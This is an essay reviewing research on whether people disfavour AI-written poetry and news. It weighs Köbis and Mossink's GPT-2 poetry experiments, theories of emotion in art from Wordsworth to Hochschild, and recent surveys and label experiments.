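Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tested subjective questions with little emotional content. The paper begins with a model that separates two reasons for marking down a machine's answer: believing that machines are less able, and disliking them whatever their ability. An evaluator accepts an answer when

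E[q | s, g] ≥ c_g

Here q is the quality of the answer, s is what the evaluator can tell from reading it, g is the kind of author (human or algorithm), and c_g is the evaluator's distaste for that kind of author. The left side is the quality the evaluator expects after reading the answer and learning who wrote it.

Suppose she expects economists' answers to be worth 6 out of 10 and chatbots' answers 4, and then reads one that looks like an 8. On a subjective question, she may give her prior belief and her impression equal weight, so she estimates the answer's quality at 7 if an economist wrote it and 6 if a chatbot did. On an objective question, she might give her impression nine-tenths of the weight, which makes the estimates 7.8 and 7.6. Her beliefs about chatbots' ability then make little difference, but any distaste for them remains. Aversion only on subjective questions would therefore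 suggest that beliefs about ability are the cause, while aversion on both kinds would suggest distaste.

Antoniou's participants judged whether answers to five economic questions were correct, after learning that the answers came from human economists or from AI chatbots. The study found no evidence that they favoured the economists. This fits the idea that emotion, rather than subjectivity, provokes resistance, but it also fits the general decline in aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. Asking whether an answer is "correct" may also make even a subjective question seem objective.

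Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, studied writing meant to move people. They recruited 1,491 volunteers to write messages asking for donations to a food bank, and told some that a group of people would judge the messages and others that an AI would. Among volunteers who gave food shortages a lower priority, those who expected an AI judge spent 36 to 40 seconds less on writing than those who expected human judges, a drop of 12–14%. The type of judge made no detectable difference to more committed volunteers.

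Volunteers thought the AI would be worse at identifying effective messages. This belief statistically accounted for about a quarter of the drop in writing time among less committed volunteers.

Abel and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more attentive to emotion. They told one group, truthfully, that it would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. These volunteers were much more likely to think that emotional language would earn a good score, but they did not consider the AI a fairer or more effective judge or work any harder for it. Castelo and colleagues had more success by describing dating as a matter of data, so it may be easier to persuade people that a task suits a machine than that a machine is suited to emotional tasks.

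As in Lee's experiment, the volunteers in Abel and colleagues' study may simply have resented being judged by an algorithm. The study also had no unemotional writing task for comparison. The first problem doesn't apply to the people who rated the messages, since they weren't being judged. When asked how they would feel about a charity that used AI to pick its appeals, about 30% of them said they would be less likely to donate, and 3% said more likely. When those who were less likely to donate explained why, 40% mentioned a lack of authenticity and only 12% mentioned AI's lack of emotional understanding. When the volunteers could donate part of their bonus, those with an AI judge gave 4.5–6% less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

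### Why people use AI for comfort and still mark it down

Wenger and colleagues note that millions of people now regularly encounter AI systems designed to respond to their emotions. People may use these systems even if they prefer human comfort and rate the same words lower when told AI wrote them, because a good enough reply can outweigh the penalty for the AI label. Suppose a person's reply would score 5.0 and an AI's would score 5.6 if readers thought a human had written it. If the AI label lowers the score by 0.4 points, the AI's reply still scores 5.2, and its reader is better off with it than with the person's reply.

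Experiments also make human comfort unusually easy to get. Participants in the card task could have a human reply whenever they wanted one, with no burden on themselves or anyone else. Someone who can't sleep at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to. Wenger and colleagues list constant availability and freedom from fatigue among the advantages of AI empathy, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues add that people may confide more in a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. So a person who would always pick the human deck in an experiment could still talk to a chatbot most nights.

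Human poems are easier to get than human comfort. Anyone with a library card can find more poems than they could ever read, at any hour and without imposing on a friend. So people's willingness to take comfort from a machine is a poor guide to whether they will want to read its poems.

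## In what sense could creative writing be emotional work?

Köbis and Mossink say that poetry expresses deep emotion, so it is plausible that people see writing it as emotional work. But writing can involve emotion in at least three ways. The author may have to feel something (expression), the text may have to make its reader feel something (arousal), or the author may have to manage feelings for other people as part of a job (emotional labour). A program that feels nothing can't satisfy someone who wants expression, but it might still make a reader cry. So if people reject machine poets because poetry is emotional, it matters which of these they mean.

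### Feeling in the author

The best-known version of the idea that poets must feel emotion comes from William Wordsworth. His *Preface to Lyrical Ballads* (1800) calls all good poetry "the spontaneous overflow of powerful feelings". In his account, the poet recalls an emotion in a calm mood and dwells on it until the calm fades and a similar emotion replaces it. Wordsworth says this second emotion "does itself actually exist in the mind", and that successful composition generally begins in that state.

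Wordsworth does not think a poet needs to have lived through the events in the poem. He thinks poets are unusually good at summoning passions without any immediate cause, and that they may briefly confuse their own feelings with those of the people they describe. He admits that imitating passions is "in some degree mechanical" compared with real action and suffering.

In *What Is Art?* (1897), the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy argued that art requires feeling in both author and audience. His example is a boy who tells people about meeting a wolf. If the boy feels his fear again as he describes the wood and the wolf's movements, and his listeners become frightened too, he has made art. It is still art if he invented the encounter but had often been afraid of a wolf. A groan of pain is not art, even if it makes others suffer, because the person groaning isn't deliberately passing the feeling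 on.

Tolstoy called the transfer of feeling from artist to audience "infection," and thought it depended above all on the artist's sincerity. He writes that when readers sense that an author does not feel what the words express, they resist at once, and even the cleverest technique repels them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics*, the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who wrote *The Principles of Art* (1938), thought that a person who expresses an emotion starts with a disturbance she can't identify and finds out what it is by expressing it. A poet writing about her late grandmother's kitchen might assume that she is sad and discover, as she gets the lines right, that she is mostly angry. She could not have planned the poem, because she didn't yet know what it would express. Wordsworth's poet and Tolstoy's storyteller, by contrast, know what they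 feel before they pass it on.

### Feeling in the reader

Advertisers, thriller writers and many others try to make readers feel something without claiming to feel it themselves. Collingwood did not count this as art. He thought a writer who decides beforehand to make the audience weep, and then picks the means, is practising a craft, like a carpenter building a table from a plan. He called such work amusement if the audience discharges the emotion on the spot, and magic if they carry it into practical life, as warriors carry courage from a war dance. He classed most of Shakespeare as amusement, though he allowed that the same play could also contain art.

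Readers may be unable to tell whether a writer felt anything. In an 1802 appendix, Wordsworth argued that the earliest poets wrote from real passion and that later ones copied their figures of speech without it. Audiences admired the copies because both kinds of writing excited them and they had no "infallible perception of the true" to make them reject the false. He was complaining about poets such as Samuel Johnson and William Cowper, but a language model also learns to write poetry by imitating earlier poets.

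It is hard to judge a poem by the feelings it arouses, because readers bring feelings of their own. Someone whose grandmother has just died may cry at a clumsy poem about a kitchen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the critic I. A. Richards tested people's responses to poems to try to judge the poems' value, and found no uniformity. Philosophers now separate the cause of an emotion from its target, so the poem can cause the reader's tears while their target is her grandmother. A reader who says "it saddened me" is then describing herself, while "it was sad" is a judgment about the poem that other readers can dispute.

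### The case for ignoring the author's feelings

Eliot (1919), in *Tradition and the Individual Talent*, attacked the idea that a poem conveys its author's emotion. He compared the poet's mind to a piece of platinum in a chamber of oxygen and sulphur dioxide. The gases form an acid only if the platinum is there, but the acid contains no platinum and the metal does not change. Eliot argued that the poet's mind similarly combines feelings, phrases and images into something that is not a record of the poet's life. He thought poets could use emotions they had never experienced just as well as familiar ones, and that the intensity of the artistic process mattered rather than the intensity of the emotions. He called Wordsworth's "emotion recollected in tranquillity" an inexact formula and described poetry as "an escape from emotion".

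Eliot's theory of poetry as an escape from emotion gives machine poets less support than it might seem to. The poet's mind, which he compared to a platinum catalyst, works on the impressions and experiences it has stored, and he added that only people with emotions know what it means to want to escape them. He also didn't think most readers shared his view. He wrote that many people appreciate sincere emotion in verse, while fewer appreciate technical excellence. If he was right about readers, his theory is a poor guide to how they will react to a machine's poem.

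A simpler objection from philosophers is that a sad tune need not come from a sad composer. Alan Tormey argued along these lines against John Dewey, who thought that a work's expressive qualities reflect its author's inner state (Chao, 2023). John Hospers, following O. K. Bouwsma, said the sadness is in the music itself, which is slow and low like sad people's movements and voices. Guy Sircello replied that we also use emotion words for the attitude an artist takes towards a subject.

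On Hospers's view, the kitchen poem could be tender no matter who or what wrote it, but on Sircello's, calling it tender may mean that somebody treated the kitchen tenderly. A reader who learns that nobody did might then want to retract the description.

The emotion could also belong to an imagined persona, which is one of the accounts of music listed in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, the "I" of a poem need not be the poet. A program can invent a grieving speaker as well as a human can, so a reader who cares only about the speaker's grief has no reason to mind who wrote the poem.

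Collingwood's theory also has problems. He identified the artwork with an experience in people's minds, which implies that two readers who disagree about a poem are discussing different works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could have avoided this, with little change to his theory, by identifying the work with the physical object. His distinction between art and craft is harder to defend. If artists can't know beforehand what they will express, they can't set out to write a tragedy. Mounce objected that one work can both aim at an effect and express a feeling, as Allen (2014) explains in *Mounce and Collingwood on Art and Craft*.

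Some philosophers have tried to defend part of the theory. Dilworth's *Artistic Expression as Interpretation* (2004) proposes that artists interpret their initial emotions rather than express them. Hopkins's *Imaginative Understanding, Affective Profiles, and the Expression of Emotion in Art* defends something close to Collingwood's claim that expressing an emotion is a way of coming to understand it. But theories that define art as expression have largely fallen out of favour, as Collins notes in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression*. Readers may still accept them, and a reader can dislike machine poetry because she thinks poets must feel, even if philosophers have good arguments against that view.

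### Managing feelings for a living

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors. It means inducing or suppressing feeling, for a wage, to keep up an outward appearance that produces the right state of mind in others. Flight attendants work up warmth so that passengers feel safe and welcome, while bill collectors hold back sympathy so that debtors feel alarmed. Hochschild calls it "emotion work" when people do the same thing in private, such as when a guest summons up cheer for the host's sake.

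Jobs that require emotional labour share three features. The worker deals with the public face to face or by voice, the worker has to produce an emotional state in another person, and the employer has some control over the worker's emotional activities. Hochschild says doctors and lawyers meet only two of these criteria because no supervisor checks their feelings.

A poet usually meets only one of Hochschild's criteria for emotional labour. She may want to move her readers, but she does not deal with them in person and has no manager telling her how to feel. Hochschild's table of professional jobs with substantial emotional labour includes publicity writers and radio announcers, but not authors or reporters. According to The Society Pages, Hochschild has complained that people now use the term for household duties and other burdens it was never meant to cover. Applying it to all poetry would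 stretch it similarly.

Part of Hochschild's account does fit poets, though. She distinguishes surface acting, in which a worker only appears patient or cheerful, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel that way. Wordsworth's poet does something close to deep acting when he revives an emotion to write from it.

### Six texts

We cannot tell whether writing a text is emotional work just from knowing that it is poetry or journalism. The table classifies six texts by what readers would ordinarily expect of them, which is a judgment rather than a measurement.

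| Text | Must the author feel it? | Should it move the reader? | Is writing it emotional labour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obituary | Only if a friend or relative writes it | Usually | Partly, if the writer talks to the family |
| Report from a war | No | Often, though its main purpose is to inform | Partly, if the reporter interviews survivors |
| Market summary | No | No | No |
| Love poem | Yes, if the poet gives it to a lover | Yes | No |
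| Greeting-card verse | No | Yes | Nearly, but without contact with the public |
| Rhyme for remembering the months | No | No | No |

A newspaper's obituary writer can write well about a man she never met, but if his daughter writes the obituary, readers will assume she means every word. The staff writer may do emotional labour when she phones the widow and tries to make her feel understood, as Hochschild's funeral director does with the bereaved. But she does that labour during the call, and could write the obituary afterwards without feeling much.

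A report on the shelling of a hospital may upset readers more than most poems do, even if the reporter keeps her own reactions out of it. She may also have to control her fear to get the story, but Hochschild would not call that control emotional labour. Hochschild discusses steelworkers who suppress fear while walking on girders hundreds of feet up, and says they do it for practical reasons, not to affect how anyone else feels.

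Whether a love poem counts as emotional work depends on how the poet uses it. A woman who receives one from her husband will probably mind if she finds out that he felt nothing when he wrote it. If she reads the same poem in an anthology, she may not care whether the poet was in love.

A greeting card writer, by contrast, may write a dozen anniversary verses in a morning, following an editor's brief, for couples she will never meet. The card can still be sincere, because the person who chose and signed it means the words.

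The rhyme for the months shows that verse need not involve emotion. Wordsworth discussed a similar case, a comic stanza by Johnson about walking into the Strand and meeting a man with his hat in his hand. Wordsworth thought it pointless to argue that the stanza isn't poetry, and objected instead that its images neither come from feeling nor excite any. He also thought the proper opposite of poetry was "Matter of Fact, or Science", rather than prose. By that division, the rhyme for the months belongs with the market summary, and a harrowing war report has something in common with a love poem.

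A researcher who compares reactions to a love poem and a market summary can't assume the result holds for poetry and journalism in general. If she compared a rhyme for remembering the number of days in each month with an obituary, the journalism would be the more emotional text.

Collingwood would have disputed the rows that contain only "no". He thought that all language expresses emotion, even mathematical symbols, and that poetry and scientific writing don't differ in kind. But if every text expresses emotion, then emotion can't explain why people would accept a machine's market summary and reject its love poem, unless some texts express more of it than others.

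### What each sense implies about machine authors

If readers reject machine poems because they want an author who feels, training the model to write better poems will not remove their objection. It would disappear only if readers came to believe that the machine had feelings, or stopped caring whether it did.

If readers care only about what they feel themselves, they should rate a text that moves them as highly when a machine wrote it as when a human did. They may still expect a machine's poem not to move them, and say so in a survey.

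The researcher with the kitchen poem could test this by repeating her label experiment with a clumsy, a competent and a superb version. If the AI label lowers the ratings of all three versions by 0.6 points, this would suggest that readers want the author to feel something. If it lowers the clumsy version's rating by 0.6 points, the competent one's by 0.3 and the superb one's not at all, this would suggest that readers mainly want to be moved.

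The test would be less clear if the label itself made the poem less moving. Tolstoy's account implies that it could, because he thought readers resist a work when they sense that its author does not feel what it expresses. A reader who cares only about being moved may therefore still rate the superb version lower, because believing that nobody felt anything stops it from moving her.

Tolstoy would have more trouble with a machine's poem that moved readers who didn't know where it came from. He calls infection the one sure sign of art, so the poem would seem to qualify, but he also says that a work without a sincere author is not art. He could reply that these readers had mistaken excitement for infection, since he thought most of the educated public could no longer tell the two apart. But if he can dismiss their reaction this way, no reader's reaction could count against his theory.

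Readers who share Collingwood's view of art should object to any writing produced to a plan, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A language model told to write a sad poem about a kitchen starts with the effect already chosen, and so does a copywriter given the same instructions. A label saying that a copywriter wrote the poem to order should therefore lower its rating too. If only the AI label lowers it, readers are probably not objecting to craft, in Collingwood's sense of making something to a plan.

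For emotional labour, the prediction depends on what people value about it. Hochschild observes that a flight attendant's manner is part of the service, but a factory worker's feelings about wallpaper are not part of making it. A widow may want the person writing her husband's obituary to listen to her, and a program would not give her that, even if it wrote a better obituary. But emotional labour can harm the people who do it. One flight attendant told Hochschild that after a long trip she was exhausted but couldn't stop giggling and chattering. People who see greeting-card verse as forced cheer may be happy to let a machine write it.

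## Do people see poetry as more emotional work than journalism?

Köbis and Mossink tested whether readers could tell a language model's poems from human ones, and which they liked better. They didn't ask anyone how emotional it is to write a poem. The idea that people see poetry as emotional work came afterwards, as a possible explanation of the results. They posted the paper online in May 2020, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published it in a 2021 volume. Its two experiments involved 830 people and GPT-2, a model much weaker than today's.

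### Amateur poets against GPT-2

For the first experiment, 30 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each wrote a poem of at least eight lines. Köbis and Mossink supplied the two opening lines and promised €2 to anyone whose poem won a later competition. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2 on work by poets such as Robert Frost and William Blake, gave it the same opening lines, and selected ten of its poems to compete with the human ones.

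The 192 judges each read ten pairs of poems, one by a human and one by GPT-2, and picked the poem they preferred from each pair. One of the ten choices determined who received €2. The money went to the human poem's writer if the judge had picked that poem, and to another randomly chosen person otherwise, so judges had no reason to choose the human poem out of generosity. All the judges knew that GPT-2 had written one poem in each pair, but Köbis and Mossink told only half of them which one.

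Judges chose human poems in 1,091 of 1,915 comparisons, or 57%. Informed judges chose them an average of 5.82 times out of ten and uninformed judges 5.59 times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The uninformed judges also tried to identify the human poem in each pair, with €0.50 at stake. They were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. So their slight preference for the human poems must have come from something in the poems themselves, not from recognising them as human.

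### Professional poets against GPT-2

People who had a few minutes to write a poem for €2 were weak competition, so in the second experiment Köbis and Mossink compared poems by professionals, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, with poems by the largest version of GPT-2. They gave the model the first two lines of each professional poem, and it produced several continuations. For some judges, the researchers agreed on the best continuation. For others, they drew one at random.

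Human poems won 64.9% of the comparisons. The 384 judges chose them slightly less often when they knew which ones were human:

| Condition | Human poems chosen, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Judges knew which poem was human | 6.44 |
| Judges did not know | 6.54 |
| Researchers picked GPT-2's best poem | 6.23 |
| Researchers drew GPT-2's poem at random | 6.69 |

How the researchers selected GPT-2's poems made a significant difference to judges' preferences, but telling judges who wrote the poems did not. Köbis and Mossink had predicted that informed judges would prefer human poems more strongly. They tested this with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the results 13.55 times as likely if the information had no effect as if it had the predicted one. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of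 telling judges runs from 0.43 fewer human poems chosen out of ten to 0.23 more. Even at the top of that range, knowing the author would shift about one choice in 40 toward the human poem.

A separate group of 185 people took the paid detection test. They identified the human poem 6.55 times out of ten when the researchers had drawn GPT-2's poem at random, and 5.37 times when the researchers had picked GPT-2's best poem. Only the first figure was significantly better than chance. The claim in the paper's subtitle that people "cannot differentiate" AI-generated from human-written poetry therefore applies at most to machine poems that a person has selected. Even for those, the evidence that people were guessing is weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.79.

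Loyalty to famous poets doesn't seem to explain the preference for human poems either. Judges who could name more of the poets did not choose human poems significantly more often, although people who could name more of them did better on the detection test.

The judges also rated whom they would trust more to write poetry, on a scale from 0 (a human) to 100 (an algorithm). Their average was 19.5, with a standard deviation of 20.7. These ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with the number of human poems a judge chose, so stated preference accounts for less than 2% of the variation in choices. The direction of this link is unclear. On the scale as described, a positive correlation would mean that people who trusted algorithms more chose more human poems. Köbis and Mossink interpret it the other way round, so they presumably reversed the scale before calculating the correlation.

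### Why the choices say little about aversion

The simplest explanation for why the judges preferred the human poems is that those poems were better. Judges who didn't know which poems were algorithmic chose the human ones about as often as judges who did, and a blind preference does not show prejudice against algorithms. Köbis and Mossink nevertheless describe the choices as revealing an aversion to algorithmic poetry.

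The experiments could still have missed some aversion, because uninformed judges knew that a machine had written one poem in each pair and may have avoided the one they suspected. But they would often have guessed wrong, especially in the first experiment, while informed judges knew which poem was the machine's. If people were avoiding the machine's work, informed judges should have chosen the human poem more often than uninformed judges did.

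Choosing between two poems is also a less sensitive measure than rating each one. A judge who would rate the human poem 6 out of 7 and the AI poem 4 will choose the human poem whether or not the AI label lowers her rating of the AI poem by half a point. The label can change her choice only when she likes the two poems about equally or slightly prefers the AI poem.

The measure was not very sensitive. Replacing a random GPT-2 poem with its best one shifted only 0.46 choices out of ten. If knowing the author had mattered as much, informed judges should have chosen the human poem about 0.5 more times out of ten, well above the confidence interval's upper limit of 0.23. A smaller penalty for the AI label remains possible.

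So the choices give little support to the idea that people object to machines writing poetry. The evidence for an objection is the average of 19.5 on the trust question, and the explanation about emotional work has to account for that average.

### From dislike to emotion

Köbis and Mossink reason in three steps:

1. People dislike algorithms on emotional tasks.
2. People dislike the idea of algorithms writing poetry.
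3. So people may see writing poetry as an emotional task.

They present this as "one interpretation". It isn't proof, because people could dislike algorithmic poetry for other reasons.

People's distrust of algorithms on a task is weaker evidence that the task is emotional if they also distrust algorithms on many unemotional tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are emotional, and people distrust algorithms on nine in ten of those. If they also distrust algorithms on six in ten unemotional tasks, their distrust on a given task raises the probability that it is emotional from 50% to 60%. If they distrust algorithms on only one in ten unemotional tasks, the probability rises to 90%. The first case seems more realistic, because people also resist algorithms in hiring, law and public safety.

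The first step is also shaky, because the experiments that Köbis and Mossink cite for it varied objectivity rather than emotion.

The comparison with journalism is the best support for the inference. Köbis and Mossink added an item about poetry to Castelo and colleagues' trust scale, which already included one about writing newspaper articles. Participants were significantly more approving of algorithms as journalists than as poets, and a general reluctance to use machines can't explain that difference.

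The paper gives the size of that difference only in its online materials, and "significantly" doesn't mean it was large. With 384 people answering both questions, a gap of two or three points out of 100 could be statistically significant. Even a large gap would show only that people trust algorithms less with poems, not that emotion is the reason. Testing that would have taken two more questions asking people to rate how emotional each task was, which the study didn't include.

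Other writers have been less cautious. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) said the research generally affirmed that people are averse to algorithms, especially to algorithmic content they see as emotional rather than mechanical. It added that AI might therefore disrupt journalism more easily than poetry or music. But the experiments did not show that people saw the poems as emotional, and they did not measure reactions to machine-written news.

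### Other differences between poems and news

People might trust a machine more with a news article than with a poem because the article's facts can be checked. An editor can confirm that a bridge closed on Tuesday, but has no similar way to confirm that a poem about it is good. Castelo and colleagues studied this difference in objectivity, which would produce the same result as a difference in emotion.

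Readers also expect more originality from poetry than from journalism. A football match report can follow the same structure as last week's and still inform readers, but a poet who reused a structure that way would disappoint people. Someone who thinks algorithms can only recombine what they have copied could trust them with the match report but not the poem, without considering feelings.

Poems are also more often about the person writing them than journalism is. A reader may want a poem to say what its author has seen or believes, even if it is a dry, philosophical poem about time or God. Self-expression overlaps with emotion but is distinct from it, since a reporter can write movingly about strangers without revealing anything about himself.

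The comparison with journalism may also reflect what people had seen machines do by 2020. News organisations had already begun to publish automatically generated stories, but few people would have seen a good poem by a machine. Participants may have answered the trust questions after reading ten of GPT-2's poems and none of its news stories. If so, the comparison partly reflects aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' narrow sense, a reaction to seeing an algorithm fail.

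Attitudes to human journalists could also matter. *Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2019 survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, which asked whether a human professional or an AI would make more accurate decisions when creating news articles. People who trusted the media less were more favourable to the AI, as were people further to the political right. The link with trust was weak. Each extra point of media trust went with 0.08 points less support for the AI, both measured on seven-point scales. But some people may approve of a machine journalist because they dislike human journalists, and few people have a similar dislike of poets.

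The same survey suggests that Europeans at the time preferred humans for news too, even if they approved of algorithms more as journalists than as poets. On a scale from 1 for the human to 7 for the AI, the average for creating news was 3.18, below the midpoint of 4. That is about 36 out of 100 on Köbis and Mossink's scale, compared with their 19.5 for poetry. The questions and the participants were too different for the 17-point gap to be a good estimate.

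### What people have said since 2025

In more recent surveys, the rankings depend on whether people are judging a machine's ability or saying how much they would like its work. For its *Artificial Intelligence* survey in August 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,122 US adults how capable AI would be in ten years, compared with people who do each kind of work professionally. The results are below.

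| Work | AI better | About equal | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating visual art | 28% | 24% | 35% |
| Writing news articles | 27% | 24% | 35% |
| Writing novels | 20% | 22% | 45% |
| Writing legislation | 20% | 16% | 45% |
| Writing TV scripts | 19% | 26% | 43% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 13% | 20% | 54% |

People expected AI to be better at journalism than at writing novels, which fits the ranking that Köbis and Mossink found. But emotion doesn't explain the table as a whole well. Legislation is among the least emotional kinds of writing, yet people expected AI to do as badly at it as at novels. They also expected AI to be as good at visual art as at news, perhaps because they had seen what image generators could do.

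Opinions of AI's current abilities differed less. In the same survey, 46% said AI was worse than professionals at writing news articles and 48% said it was worse at writing TV scripts. That two-point difference is well within the margin of error of about four points.

A year later, YouGov asked 1,110 US adults whether AI is better or worse than people at answering different kinds of questions. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said better and 18% said worse. For questions that require creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. These results contrast factual knowledge with creativity, so they support the explanations based on objectivity and originality at least as well as the one based on emotion.

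When people said how much they would mind, news did worse than the arts. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025) covers a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. It asked people to imagine learning that AI had been involved in something they had already encountered, such as a painting they really liked or a news article they felt informed by. They then said whether this would change their view:

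| What AI had made or helped to make | Would like it less | No change |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 56% | 36% |
| Painting | 49% | 48% |
| Song | 38% | 58% |

This is the opposite of what we would expect if people objected most to machines doing emotional work. The scenarios also remove one reason for the low trust in algorithmic poets, since people who already like a song don't need to worry that it will be bad. A likely explanation is that readers rely on a journalist to get the facts right, so learning how an article was written can give them reason to doubt it, while learning who wrote a song doesn't change the fact that they enjoyed it.

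The comparison is limited because a song isn't a poem, and many people like songs without listening to the words. Pew Research Center also found that 53% of adults under 30 would like the song less, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over, so younger people may distinguish less between songs and news.

The strongest reaction in the survey was to a political speech. If people learned that a candidate had used AI to help write a speech they liked, 71% would like the candidate less. A speech can be emotional, but it is also supposed to express what the candidate thinks, so a voter could object to AI's help even with a dry speech about tax. The question was also about liking the candidate, and people may judge a person who used AI more harshly than the text it produced.

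Other polls also show little sign that people are happier with machine-written news than with machine-made entertainment or art. In Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*, roughly three-quarters of Americans prefer news made by people, a similar share prefer human-made entertainment, and about two-thirds prefer human-made art.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in six countries. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, according to Reporterzy.info, a Polish site about journalism.

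The closest recent result on books comes from a YouGov poll conducted with Black Château, a book-marketing firm, and reported in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises*. In the poll, 61% of readers said they would feel less fulfilled if they discovered that AI had written a book they had read, and 20% said they would feel no different. The 61% is close to Pew's 56% for news articles, but the pollsters asked different questions of different people, and the question about books did not distinguish novels from other kinds of books. None of these surveys compared poems with news.

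### Crossing genre with emotion

A better test would include emotional and unemotional examples of both genres. A researcher could ask people whom they would trust more to write one of four texts, using the same scale from 0 for a human to 100 for an algorithm. The averages in this table are invented to show what two explanations predict:

| Text | If only emotion matters | If only genre matters |
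|---|---|---|
| Love poem | 20 | 20 |
| Rhyme for remembering the months | 40 | 20 |
| Report on survivors of a war | 20 | 40 |
| Summary of share prices | 40 | 40 |

Both explanations predict the same answers for the love poem and the share prices. If participants in 2020 pictured something like those two texts when they read "poetry" and "newspaper articles", their answers couldn't have shown which explanation was right. Asking people about the rhyme and the war report can help distinguish between the two explanations.

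The researcher would need several texts of each kind, because people might object to one war report for reasons specific to that war. She should also ask a separate group how much writing each text requires feeling emotion, and how much it requires understanding other people's emotions. If the same people rated emotion and trust, those who disliked the machine might exaggerate the emotion to justify their answer. If answers varied as much as they did in Köbis and Mossink's experiment, she would need about 540 people, each judging one text, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of emotion across both genres. She would need about four times as many to detect a five-point difference between emotion's effect on poems and its effect on news.

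Even this design would not isolate emotion, since a love poem is also more personal than a rhyme about the months, and harder to check. She could reduce the problem by changing one feature at a time. To test emotion, she could compare two reports on the same flood with equally checkable facts, one about water levels and the other about what families lost. If people trusted the algorithm less with the report about the families, emotion would matter even when objectivity stayed the same. She could test self-expression with two equally emotional love poems, one about the poet's own marriage and the other in the voice of an invented sailor. Lower trust in the algorithm for the poem about the marriage would mean that self-expression matters apart from emotion.

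Originality needs a similar comparison, such as between a love poem that closely follows a famous model and one in a form the poet invented.

The remaining difficulty is that people asked whom they trust to write something will think about who would do it well. So the researcher could first collect human and machine versions of each text that readers rate equally good without knowing who wrote them. She could then tell participants about those ratings and ask which version they would rather read. If people still preferred the human's love poem but didn't care who wrote the rhyme, low expectations of the machine would be a much less likely explanation.

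## Is the penalty for an AI label larger on poems and stories than on news?

If people rate machine poems lower because poetry takes feeling, an AI label should lower ratings of poems more than ratings of news reports. Few studies have put the same label on both. Researchers have run dozens of label experiments on news and fewer on poems and stories. They have mostly asked news readers whether they believed an article and poetry readers whether they liked a poem. This limits comparisons between the two, though some papers give enough detail to attempt one.

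### News reports

Some early studies of automated news used no label. In a 2014 experiment by Clerwall, people rated news reports without knowing that software had written some of them. According to Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, readers found the human reports significantly more pleasant, but the ratings did not differ significantly on the other eleven qualities.

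Researchers who used labels had some reason to expect an AI label to improve readers' opinions of news. Communication scholars have proposed a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that news from a machine must be objective. Waddell describes experiments in which the AI label helped, others in which it hurt, and many in which it had no detectable effect. In two studies Waddell published in 2018, readers found news less credible and less newsworthy when they believed a machine had written it.

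In *Readers’ perception of computer-generated news*, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2018) varied both who wrote an article and who was named as its author, to separate the effect of the text from that of its label. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, pooled 12 studies of automated news with 4,473 participants. They found no overall difference in credibility, a small advantage for human-written articles in quality and a very large one in readability. People also rated articles higher on all three measures when they thought a human had written them, so Graefe and Bohlken warned that news organisations might be tempted not to disclose automation.

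Two later meta-analyses also found that the AI label makes news slightly less credible. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, covered 30 experiments, and Kim, Lee and Park covered 31 studies with 41 effects. Wang and Huang found no overall effect on how people evaluated the news, but they did find a significant penalty for social and political stories compared with environmental ones. Kim and colleagues expected a larger penalty on topics tied to people's values, and found a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

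Neither comparison is really about emotion. A political story about a tax bill is seldom moving, while an environmental story about a flood may be harrowing.

The largest recent experiments on news, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first of two experiments, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate they were or how likely they would be to share them. For each news story, participants saw either the original headline or ChatGPT's version. Labelling ChatGPT's versions as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 6. Overall, the AI label lowered a headline's rating by 2.66 percentage points, less than a third of the 9.33-point drop from a "false" label.

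The label also lowered ratings of headlines that people had written. Altay and Gilardi report that Longoni and colleagues found the same in an earlier American study, for both true and false headlines. When nobody saw any labels, readers rated ChatGPT's headlines slightly more accurate than the originals, by 0.23 points, which is about as much as the label lowered the rating of a ChatGPT headline.

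In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". Participants who read that AI had only polished the text, or had written a first draft of the article, did not penalise the headline. Those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article did penalise it, as did those who got no definition and had to guess what the label meant. Altay and Gilardi also describe an American study in which readers trusted full articles less when they carried an AI label. The drop in trust was much smaller when readers could see a list of the sources the AI had used. These readers seem to have worried that nobody had checked the facts, a concern that has little to do with emotion.

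Waddell tested whether the penalty depends on the topic and on whether readers notice the byline. In July 2023, 820 Americans read a report about the weather or the stock market, credited to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some reports gave only the figures, while others added a contested interpretation, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had lifted the market. Half the participants first saw a notice identifying the writer as a human or an algorithm.

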